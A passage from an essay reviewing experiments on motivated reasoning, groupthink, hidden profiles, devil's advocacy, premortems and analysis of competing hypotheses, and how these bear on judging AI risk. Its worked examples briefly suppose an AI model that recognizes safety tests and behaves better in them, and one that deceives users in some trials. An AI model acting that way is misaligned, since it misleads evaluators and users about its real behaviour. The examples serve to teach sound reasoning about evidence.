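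With the skin cream, people who scored higher on a test of numeracy (skill with numbers) did better, whatever their politics. With the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited a person's politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fit the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among less numerate people the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people look past their first impression and calculate only when that impression is unwelcome, and the numerate ones then find the mistake.

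A philosophical critique, *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024), argues that this process involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning. The objection has some merit, because the people who rechecked their sums did them correctly, and the bias lies in who rechecked.

Other teams have mostly failed to reproduce the numeracy effect. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that replicated it (in Australia), six papers that failed to, and three with mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had argued that the samples in earlier failed replications were too small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that this would answer the objection. They used the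 numbers from the original study and covered five issues, including gun control, immigration and taxes.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. This gap was practically the same at every level of numeracy, and more numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, the gap was actually smaller among more numerate people (2 points) than among less numerate people (19 points), though this difference could be due to chance.

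Not every political topic produces a gap. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine, and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans.

### Motive or prior belief?

Even a reliable gap between partisans may not be caused by motivated reasoning. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes the two most common experimental designs. In one, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but the experimenter varies its conclusion. In the other, everyone reads the same information, but the experimenter varies whether a friendly or an unfriendly source endorses it. Both designs are meant to change only whether people want to accept the information. But they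 also change how plausible it is given a person's existing beliefs, so the experimenter can't tell which change caused the result.

A calculation shows how large the problem can be. Two hypothetical readers, Gail and Hugo, have no stake in gun policy. Gail is 90% sure that a gun ban reduces crime, and Hugo is 90% sure that it increases crime. Both think 70% of studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the other 30% are worthless and right half the time. They read a study that finds the ban increases crime.

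A sound study would give this result only if Gail is wrong about the ban, so for her the chance of a sound study with this result is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The chance of a worthless study with this result is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. She should therefore give the study a 0.07/(0.07 + 0.15), or 32%, chance of being sound. The same steps give Hugo 0.63/(0.63 + 0.15), or 81%. Their sharp disagreement about the study's quality looks just like biased assimilation, even though neither of them has reasoned badly.

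Gail should also lower her confidence in the ban, from 90% to 61%, after reading a study that she thinks is probably worthless. In Guess and Coppock's data, people likewise moved toward evidence that they would have rated poorly.

Prior beliefs probably don't explain all the evidence for motivated reasoning. Kunda conceded in 1990 that they could explain many of the results she reviewed, but her caffeine experiment compared people who probably shared the same beliefs and differed in what they stood to lose. Stagnaro and colleagues asked people about their beliefs beforehand, and accounting for those beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1. A few survey questions can't capture everything a person believes, so some of the remaining effect may still come from prior beliefs. Motivated reasoning is probably real but smaller than most popular accounts suggest.

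### Groupthink

These experiments tested people one at a time. Irving Janis, a Yale psychologist, wanted to know how a group of capable people could reach a disastrous decision through discussion. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he examined historical accounts of American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

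Janis thought that groupthink arises mainly in close-knit groups. It becomes more likely when the group is cut off from outsiders, when its members have similar backgrounds, when its leader pushes a favored option, when it has no orderly procedure for weighing alternatives, and when it is under stress with little hope of a better plan. He listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- an unquestioned belief that the group is morally right
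- explaining away warnings
- contempt for opponents
- members censoring their own doubts
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- direct pressure on anyone who dissents
- self-appointed "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group

Janis's method could not test his theory of groupthink. He chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, and people who read about a fiasco tend to look for signs of bad judgment. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, so they don't reliably show how well a group reasoned. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that Janis didn't have. He put more weight on the presidents' political calculations and less on group dynamics.

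Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) tested Janis's account more systematically in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*. They had raters read historical accounts of the decisions and sort a standard set of statements about each group from most to least accurate. The raters' descriptions largely agreed with Janis about which groups had suppressed disagreement, but the results matched his account of the causes less well. Faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted the drive to agree, but how close-knit the group was and how much stress it was under did not.

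Two 1998 reviews of groupthink experiments, one by James Esser and one by Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis, reached broadly compatible conclusions. There is some evidence that directive leadership contributes to groupthink. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, for example, groups whose leader stated a preference early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts than groups whose leader encouraged discussion. How well the members knew each other made no clear difference. Turner and Pratkanis stress that studies hardly ever find the full set of groupthink conditions and symptoms together.

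The evidence therefore supports a modest part of the theory. Groups tend to examine fewer options when their leader announces a preference or when they have no procedure for considering alternatives. Janis's central claim, that closeness itself is dangerous, has little support, and the evidence does not show that the eight symptoms form a single syndrome. However, the tests of closeness are weak, because putting students together for an hour cannot recreate the closeness of a cabinet that has worked together for years.

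### Group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner asked people how much risk someone should take in situations such as leaving a secure job for a promising but uncertain one. After discussing the cases, groups recommended more risk than their members had on average beforehand. Other researchers soon found cases in which discussion made groups more cautious. Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction it already leaned. Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) showed this with French students, whose favorable view of President de Gaulle and unfavorable view of Americans both grew stronger after discussion.

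In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie asked about 60 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups with others from their own city. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after the discussions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and members of the same group ended up with more similar views.

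Psychologists have two main explanations for why discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned. On the persuasive-arguments account, the group knows more arguments for the side it favors, so its members mostly hear new reasons to believe what they already believed. On the social-comparison account, people want to be seen as holding the admired view at least as firmly as the rest of the group, so they take a more extreme position once they learn where the others stand. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis found support for both. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 in tests of persuasive arguments and about 0.44 in tests of social comparison.

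The difference matters because the first can be reasonable. Suppose three people each know two arguments for a claim and one against it, with no overlap between them. If they start at even odds and every argument doubles the odds in its direction, each person alone reaches 2 to 1, or 67%. Together they have six arguments for and three against, which justifies a more extreme view of 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three had known the same three arguments, the discussion would have given them no reason to move from 67%, and any shift would be an error.

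An observer who sees only the opinions before and after can't distinguish these cases. Even when the arguments are new, the group may have heard an unrepresentative selection, because nobody in it had looked for arguments for the other side.

### Hidden profiles

Groups can pool information only if their members say what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. One candidate was designed to be the best. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose him. When each member saw only some of his good points, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose him, although the members together still had all the information they needed. This kind of problem is called a hidden profile.

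In a smaller case, three colleagues have to choose between a northern and a southern site for an office. The northern site has six advantages and the southern site has four, all equally important.

| | Lena knows | Marc knows | Nadia knows | Group knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages of the northern site | 2 | 2 (different ones) | 2 (different ones) | 6 |
| Advantages of the southern site | 4 | 4 (the same ones) | 4 (the same ones) | 4 |

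Each of them arrives preferring the southern site, 4 to 2. They could vote at once and be unanimously wrong.

Talking helps less than one would expect. Suppose each person mentions any given fact she knows with probability 0.3. An advantage that only Lena knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while one that all three know has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³), because it is missed only if all three leave it out. On average, the group will mention about 2.6 of the southern site's four advantages and only 1.8 of the northern site's six. Lena already knows two of the northern advantages and hears, on average, 1.2 of the other four. She then counts four advantages for the southern site and 3.2 for the northern, so she still prefers the wrong site. The typical member would change her mind only if everyone mentioned more than half of what they know.

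The mistake in this example comes entirely from how the facts are distributed and how often people repeat the shared ones. Nobody is biased, dishonest or afraid to speak. Real groups may do worse, because people who already favor one site have less reason to bring up the other's advantages.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that brought out more of their unshared information made better decisions. Whether they met in person or by computer made no difference. The failure to bring out unshared information has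 the strongest experimental support of all the group failures covered here.

### Cascades in the laboratory

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the cascade model almost exactly as the theory describes it. The experiment used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light. A die roll decided which urn was in use. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. Each earned $2 for a correct guess. Like Carla in the cascade example, each student had a private clue, the drawn ball, that was right two times in three.

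Cascades formed in roughly 70% of the rounds where the order of the draws made one possible. In some cascades, student after student announced the wrong urn despite having drawn a ball that pointed to the right one. As in the model, the students were mostly making a sensible bet rather than giving in to social pressure.

Later experiments showed that people copy less than the theory recommends. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 such experiments and found that, on average, people went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded about 2 to 1. To earn the most money, they should have gone against it whenever it was more likely wrong than right. Carla, facing odds of 5 to 4, would probably have stuck with her own clue.

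That costs Carla a little money but benefits everyone after her, because they can now learn something from her answer. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) ran much longer sequences and found that cascades kept breaking and re-forming, and that right ones tended to replace wrong ones. The model's prediction that a group will lock permanently onto a mistake looks too pessimistic, at least for strangers guessing about urns.

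### What carries over to AI risk

In nearly all of this work on accuracy, the researcher knows the right answer. Stagnaro and colleagues could count mistakes because 75% is less than 84%. Nobody can score an estimate of AI catastrophe this way. So when a worried researcher and a skeptical one disagree about a paper's quality, an outside observer can't conclude from the disagreement alone that one of them is biased. They may be in the position of Gail and Hugo.

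An experimenter could still give AI researchers a study with its conclusion reversed for half of them, and see whether the two groups judged the same methods differently. To test whether motive caused the difference, she would need people with the same beliefs but different stakes, as Kunda had with men and women who drank coffee. Selection would again confound a comparison of employees with and without shares in an AI company, because people choose their employers partly based on what they already believe about AI.

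The effect sizes don't carry over either. A 9-point gap on a puzzle that members of the public solved in one sitting is very weak evidence about someone who has worked on AI for ten years. She has more to lose by changing her mind, but she also has more knowledge and more colleagues who will check her work, and the experiments don't show which matters more. They do undercut the claim that clever people are just better at fooling themselves, a convenient reason for dismissing experts. But they give experts no reason to feel immune, since in the largest replication the gap was no smaller among the most numerate participants.

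The hidden-profile result probably transfers best, because it depends on how information is distributed, not on what people want. Information about AI is very unevenly distributed; company staff see models before release and often can't discuss them, while academics, policy analysts and forecasters each know things the others don't. A meeting of all these people could easily spend its time on the few papers everyone has read. In the laboratory, however, the full set of facts always points to the right answer, which may not be true for AI risk. Stasser and Stewart (1992) also found that groups were better at uncovering a hidden profile when they believed the evidence was enough to settle the question, and few people believe that about AI catastrophe.

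The research gives little support to critics who accuse a tight-knit community of groupthink because its members are friends and share a worldview. This is true whether the community worries about AI or dismisses the danger. Critics would learn more by checking whether its leaders announce a preference early and whether it has any procedure for considering that it might be wrong.

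## Experiments on techniques for challenging a group's view

Managers and intelligence agencies have used techniques for challenging a group's view for decades. Most of these techniques make someone argue against the group, or make its members argue against their own views. Experimenters have judged them by different standards. Some asked judges to rate the group's decision, some counted the objections people raised, some asked people how confident they felt, and a few compared people's answers with the truth. A technique can do well by one standard and badly by another. For example, a group may list twenty objections to a forecast without changing it, or lose confidence in a forecast that was right.

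### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In devil's advocacy, a group splits into planners and critics. The planners write down a recommendation, along with the facts and assumptions it depends on. The critics look for everything wrong with it but don't have to propose anything better. The planners then revise it, and the exchange continues until both sides can accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the critics must also propose a rival plan based on assumptions that contradict the planners'. The two sides debate the assumptions and draw up a joint plan from the ones that survive.

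Suppose a policy institute wants to advise against licensing AI developers because it assumes that safety tests will catch a dangerous model before release. Critics using devil's advocacy would attack that assumption, while critics using dialectical inquiry would assume that the tests miss dangerous models and work out what policy follows.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Both techniques led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again. These drawbacks of the two techniques matter to a research team that has to meet every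 week. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found that both techniques also led to better decisions than consensus among middle managers.

To explain the advantage, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's performance with that of its own members. Groups that used either technique did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This is a weak test, since the best member might still have done better alone.

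Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize it as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise report that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both worked better than "expert" approaches. But the expert approach is a weak comparison. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* defines it as basing decisions on the analyses and proposals of staff experts. Someone with a devil's advocate gets a critique as well as a proposal, so part of the benefit may come from having more information.

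Researchers also disagreed about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy was better. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) suspected that earlier comparisons had been influenced by features of the laboratory task, such as the order in which people saw the material. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game with students and experienced managers. Dialectical inquiry produced the best long-term positioning, and participants liked it best, unlike in earlier experiments.

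These experiments provide only indirect evidence about forecasting. A strategy case has no single correct answer, so judges may reward a report for discussing its assumptions thoroughly, which these techniques make people do.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, tested whether it matters if a devil's advocate believes what she argues. Nemeth describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that they thought came from other members of their group, though the experimenters had written them all in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups another member, person B, argued for a high award. B's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed that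 they were B's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. In Nemeth's early work, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), a follow-up, instead measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. It included advocates whose real opinion was unknown, advocates known to agree with the position they argued, and advocates known to disagree with it. Sincere dissent, in which someone spoke up without being assigned a position, worked better than all three, including the advocates who agreed with what they argued.

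Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Listeners can discount a known role-player because she risks nothing by objecting and will drop her objections when the exercise ends. They may also have good reason to discount her, because her argument, unlike a sincere dissenter's, doesn't come with the knowledge that someone who has looked at the evidence finds it convincing.

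*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to reduce the groups' bias toward seeking information that supported their favored option.

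These experiments measured thoughts, solutions and the search for information. The best evidence on accuracy comes from a hidden-profile task, where members have to pool what they know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when no member had been right. Dissent apparently helped by making the group go through the information more thoroughly.

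An assigned critic is better than none, at least by judges' ratings, and a sincere one is better still. An AI-safety organization where everyone expects catastrophe should therefore look for a real skeptic before assigning someone to play one, and an AI company full of optimists should look for someone who is really worried. That may be hard, because people tend to join organizations whose views they share, and a dissenter who does join may find it uncomfortable to keep objecting.

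### Considering the opposite

People can also challenge their own views without a partner. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to the death-penalty experiment of 1979, in which students had rated a study more favorably when they liked its conclusion. They told some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had produced the opposite result. The request to be unbiased made little difference, but considering the opposite largely removed the bias.

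For example, suppose that in one paper an AI model deceives its users in 12 of 100 trials. A worried researcher could ask whether she would have accepted 100 trials as enough if the model had been honest in all of them. A skeptic could ask whether he would still complain that the test was artificial if the model had passed it.

Treating both results equally isn't always correct, though. In the earlier gun-ban example, Gail had good reason to trust a study less because it contradicted what she already believed. She can honestly answer "no, I would have rated it higher" without having made a mistake. The technique is a good check on whether she applies the same standard to a study's methods, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to believe the result.

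Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were of each answer. People who first wrote down a reason why their answer might be wrong were somewhat better calibrated, while writing down a reason in its favor made no difference. But asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how a historical war had ended and asked them to think of ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten ways found the actual outcome more predictable than those asked for two, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took this as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

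### The premortem

In a premortem, a group imagines that its plan has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique in a 2007 article, and Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason for the failure that they can think of, including reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
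4. The team members take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded all of them.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Writing privately keeps people from copying one another, and announcing the failure as a fact makes criticism part of the task. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had said nothing until then pointed out that a military planning program wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

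Klein supported the technique with an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might. As Collins points out, they did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A team that listed thirteen reasons instead of ten would show the same 30% increase even if the extra three were implausible. Klein nevertheless wrote that imagining an event as past improves the ability to "correctly identify" reasons by 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) repeats the figure as an improvement in people's ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes.

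Other researchers have measured changes in confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of several methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students evaluate a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined the response had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it had succeeded. In another experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone.

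Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Suppose a team gives each of its plans a 90% chance of success and lowers this to 75% after a premortem. If 75% of the plans succeed, the team's expected Brier score, where lower is better, falls from 0.21 to 0.19. If 95% succeed, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.09. Measuring only the team's confidence would show the same 15-point drop in both cases.

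A premortem may also distort how people explain failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than on their own skill or effort. They were also no more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing more research or revising a prediction. An AI company that imagined its safety plan failing might likewise think of reckless competitors before it considered its own tests.

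In the most encouraging trial, from 2016, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced program managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel scored their lists without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they more often found the severe, hard-to-predict risks that planners had missed in the real project on which the scenario was based. The trial needs repeating because it had only about 20 teams and one scenario. It is still relevant to AI, since Carpenter and colleagues regard unimagined scenarios as a major source of error, and a longer list of dangers helps a group even if the group can't say how likely each one is.

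It isn't obvious what counts as failure for a belief, as opposed to a plan. A safety researcher who imagines only that AI has caused a catastrophe will think of ways it could happen and may raise her risk estimate for that reason alone, while a skeptic who imagines only that the warnings proved wrong may lower his. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) contains a version of the exercise for language models that avoids this problem. It has the model imagine that the consensus forecast proved far too high, then that it proved far too low, and identify the false assumption or neglected evidence in each case. People could do the same with any AI forecast.

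### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from collecting support for a favorite explanation. Analysts using ACH list all the plausible hypotheses and all the important evidence, then rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). They drop evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. They add up only the negative ratings and favor the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, they check whether a few key ratings could change the answer, report their conclusions and note what future evidence to watch for.

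Suppose a new AI model has passed all its developer's safety tests, and a group wants to know whether it will behave as well in ordinary use. Hypothesis A is that it behaves well everywhere. Hypothesis B is that it recognizes tests and behaves better in them. The evidence in the table is invented. The last two columns, which are not part of ACH, give the probability of each piece of evidence if A is true and if B is true.

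| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed every safety test | +2 | +2 | 90% | 90% |
| Its written reasoning often mentions that it may be in a test | −1 | +2 | 10% | 80% |
| Tests disguised as ordinary work gave similar results | +2 | −1 | 90% | 45% |
| Users have reported few problems | +1 | −1 | 80% | 40% |
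| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−2** | | |

The matrix shows that passing the safety tests, which the developer would probably mention first, does not help distinguish A from B.

But the scoring misleads the group. ACH favors A because A has less evidence against it, while the probabilities favor B if the group starts at even odds and treats the pieces of evidence as independent. The written reasoning is eight times as likely under B. The disguised tests and the user reports are each twice as likely under A, which together makes 4 to 1 for A. The result is 2 to 1 for B, or 67%. ACH gives a different result because it ignores positive ratings and gives the same −1 to evidence with a 10% chance and evidence with a 45% chance. A harsher rater who put −2 in the second row would get a tie.

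ACH spread through Western intelligence services after a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured techniques. Congress passed the law in response to the September 11 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq. ACH's promoters assumed that it could do no harm. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested it on 50 British intelligence analysts, randomly assigning half to learn and use ACH and letting the other half use any method they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities.

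| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Total probability given to the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between how useful analysts rated the facts and how useful they were | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Neither difference in the first two rows was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate. But it didn't make them noticeably more accurate either. Random numbers would have given an average error of 33 points, so both groups did poorly. The ACH users were much better at recognizing which facts mattered, but they didn't give better probabilities.

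Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work from the same trial. Most of the ACH users had ignored the instruction to count only evidence against a hypothesis. They were also less likely than the other analysts to use the sizes of the tribes, a serious omission when one tribe made up 5% of the population and another 45%. Of the analysts without ACH, 80% had drawn up a similar matrix on their own. The trial therefore tested Heuer's scoring rules more than the value of setting out evidence in a table.

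Simple arithmetic did better. Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total, so that they added up to 100%, reduced the average error across all the analysts from 23 points to 13. A group that gives four competing explanations probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% can rescale them in a few seconds to 17%, 25%, 33% and 25%. Averaging several analysts' answers also reduced the error.

In experiments that Mandel ran in 2005, students estimated either the overall chance of a terrorist attack or the separate chances of an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by others. The separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the overall estimate. Groups that judge AI risk could easily make the same mistake. If a group estimates each route to an AI catastrophe separately, its total might be much higher than if it had estimated the overall risk directly. A mismatch between the two figures would show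 that something was wrong, but not which figure to trust.

Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates criminal cases with vague wording and sources of varying reliability. People using ACH gave probabilities no more consistent than those of people using no technique. The cases had no correct answers, so the trial could not measure accuracy. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. That would be a serious fault in AI forecasting, where many indicators rise together.

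ACH may also address a problem that many of its users don't have. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues had 191 law students choose questions to ask about a criminal suspect. Students who had learned ACH asked more questions that could clear him than incriminate him, but so did those who had only read about biases in general. In a similar kind of test, published in 2024, two-thirds of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis without any training in ACH, and only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

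### Which outcomes researchers measured

Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes calibration as the standard test for any method of reducing bias. By that standard, the record is thin:

| Outcome measured | Results |
|---|---|
| Quality of decisions or ideas, as judges rated it | Higher with devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry than with consensus; higher with sincere than with assigned dissent; higher with a premortem than with brainstorming |
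| Number of reasons | About 30% higher when people imagine an outcome as certain |
| Confidence | Lower after a premortem |
| Fair search for evidence, or fair rating of it | Better with sincere dissent and considering the opposite; no better with ACH |
| Accuracy against a known answer | Better with sincere disagreement in hidden-profile tasks; no better with ACH |
| Calibration | Somewhat better after people write down a reason against their answer |

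The techniques with the best results for accuracy and calibration are among the simplest, but neither result involved forecasting a real event. Training aimed directly at forecasting has had mixed results. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports Brier scores 6 to 11% better with training, but *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no gain in calibration from feedback.

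A group could run the missing test of premortems on its own short-run forecasts. Members would record a probability for each question, do a premortem, and record a second probability. Other members would spend the same time rereading the question instead, since a second look might help by itself. If a team's forecasts fell from 90% to 75% when the right figure was 75%, the team would need about 260 independent questions with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need more to show that the premortem beat rereading. A forecasting platform could collect that many in a year, but a small research group probably could not.

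## Experiments and tournaments on forecasting in groups

Organizers of forecasting tournaments can collect hundreds of questions with known outcomes, which few research groups can do. Between 2011 and 2015, several thousand volunteers forecast world events for a research program of the US intelligence agencies, and researchers randomly assigned many of them to different ways of working. Less than an hour of training lowered people's Brier scores by roughly 10%, and working in a team lowered them further. Other researchers have tested what happens when people see or discuss one another's answers to factual questions. Their results seem to conflict, but mostly because the experiments measured different things.

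### Seeing other people's estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of twelve, and answered every question five times. Depending on the question, between rounds they saw none of the others' answers, the group's average, or every member's answer. They earned money for getting close to the truth, but not for agreeing with one another.

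Students who saw other answers moved toward them, so the answers became much more alike, but the group's central estimate did not get significantly closer to the truth. When the twelve answers were ranked, the truth also ended up about one place nearer the edge. A group is most useful to an outsider when the truth lies in the middle, between the sixth and seventh answers. The students also became more confident, so anyone consulting such a group would hear twelve similar, confident answers and could easily trust them too much.

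Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 groups in each condition, so they could have missed a small improvement. The error fell slightly among groups that saw the average, but Lorenz and colleagues think this was due to the particular questions asked. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed so high that the average was far above the truth. Students who moved toward the average therefore usually moved in the right direction.

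An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use, the diversity prediction theorem, helps to explain the main result. For estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$ and true value $t$,

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-t)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 700 and the diversity is 600. They then discuss their guesses and move to 105, 110 and 115. The average individual squared error drops to about 117 and the diversity to about 17, so the group's squared error is still 100.

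Each of the three people has learned a lot, but someone who only wanted their average has gained nothing. Communication will therefore tend to look better in experiments that score individuals than in those that score the group's average.

### Who moves, and toward whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that communication can improve a group's average estimate too. They placed people in online networks of 40 and let them revise their estimates after seeing their neighbors' estimates. In decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of neighbors, and the group's average became more accurate. In centralized networks, one person had far more influence than the rest, and the group's accuracy depended on how good that person's estimate was.

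The average improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less. Suppose the truth is 100, and Olga says 100, Pavel says 160 and Rosa says 190, for an average of 150. If all three move halfway toward the average, the average stays at 150. If Olga knows the subject and doesn't move, while Pavel and Rosa still move halfway, to 155 and 170, the average falls to about 142. But if Olga and Pavel can see only Rosa's estimate, and each moves halfway toward it, the average rises to 170. A field in which everyone reads the same two or three prominent writers on AI risk looks more like the last case.

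The effect is unreliable. Becker later ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts, and individuals became more accurate but the groups' averages did not improve. The effect also depends on accurate people revising their estimates less than others do, which seems likely when people are guessing how many candies are in a jar. But someone may refuse to change her view on AI risk because she has better evidence, or because she has defended the same position in public for ten years.

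Communication can help even among people who share a political outlook. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2019 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarized. Discussion made like-minded groups more extreme in the Colorado experiment, but those residents argued about policies they favored or opposed, while Becker's participants exchanged numerical answers to questions of fact. A group estimating AI risk does some arguing about policy and some exchanging of numerical estimates.

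### Averaging the answers of small groups

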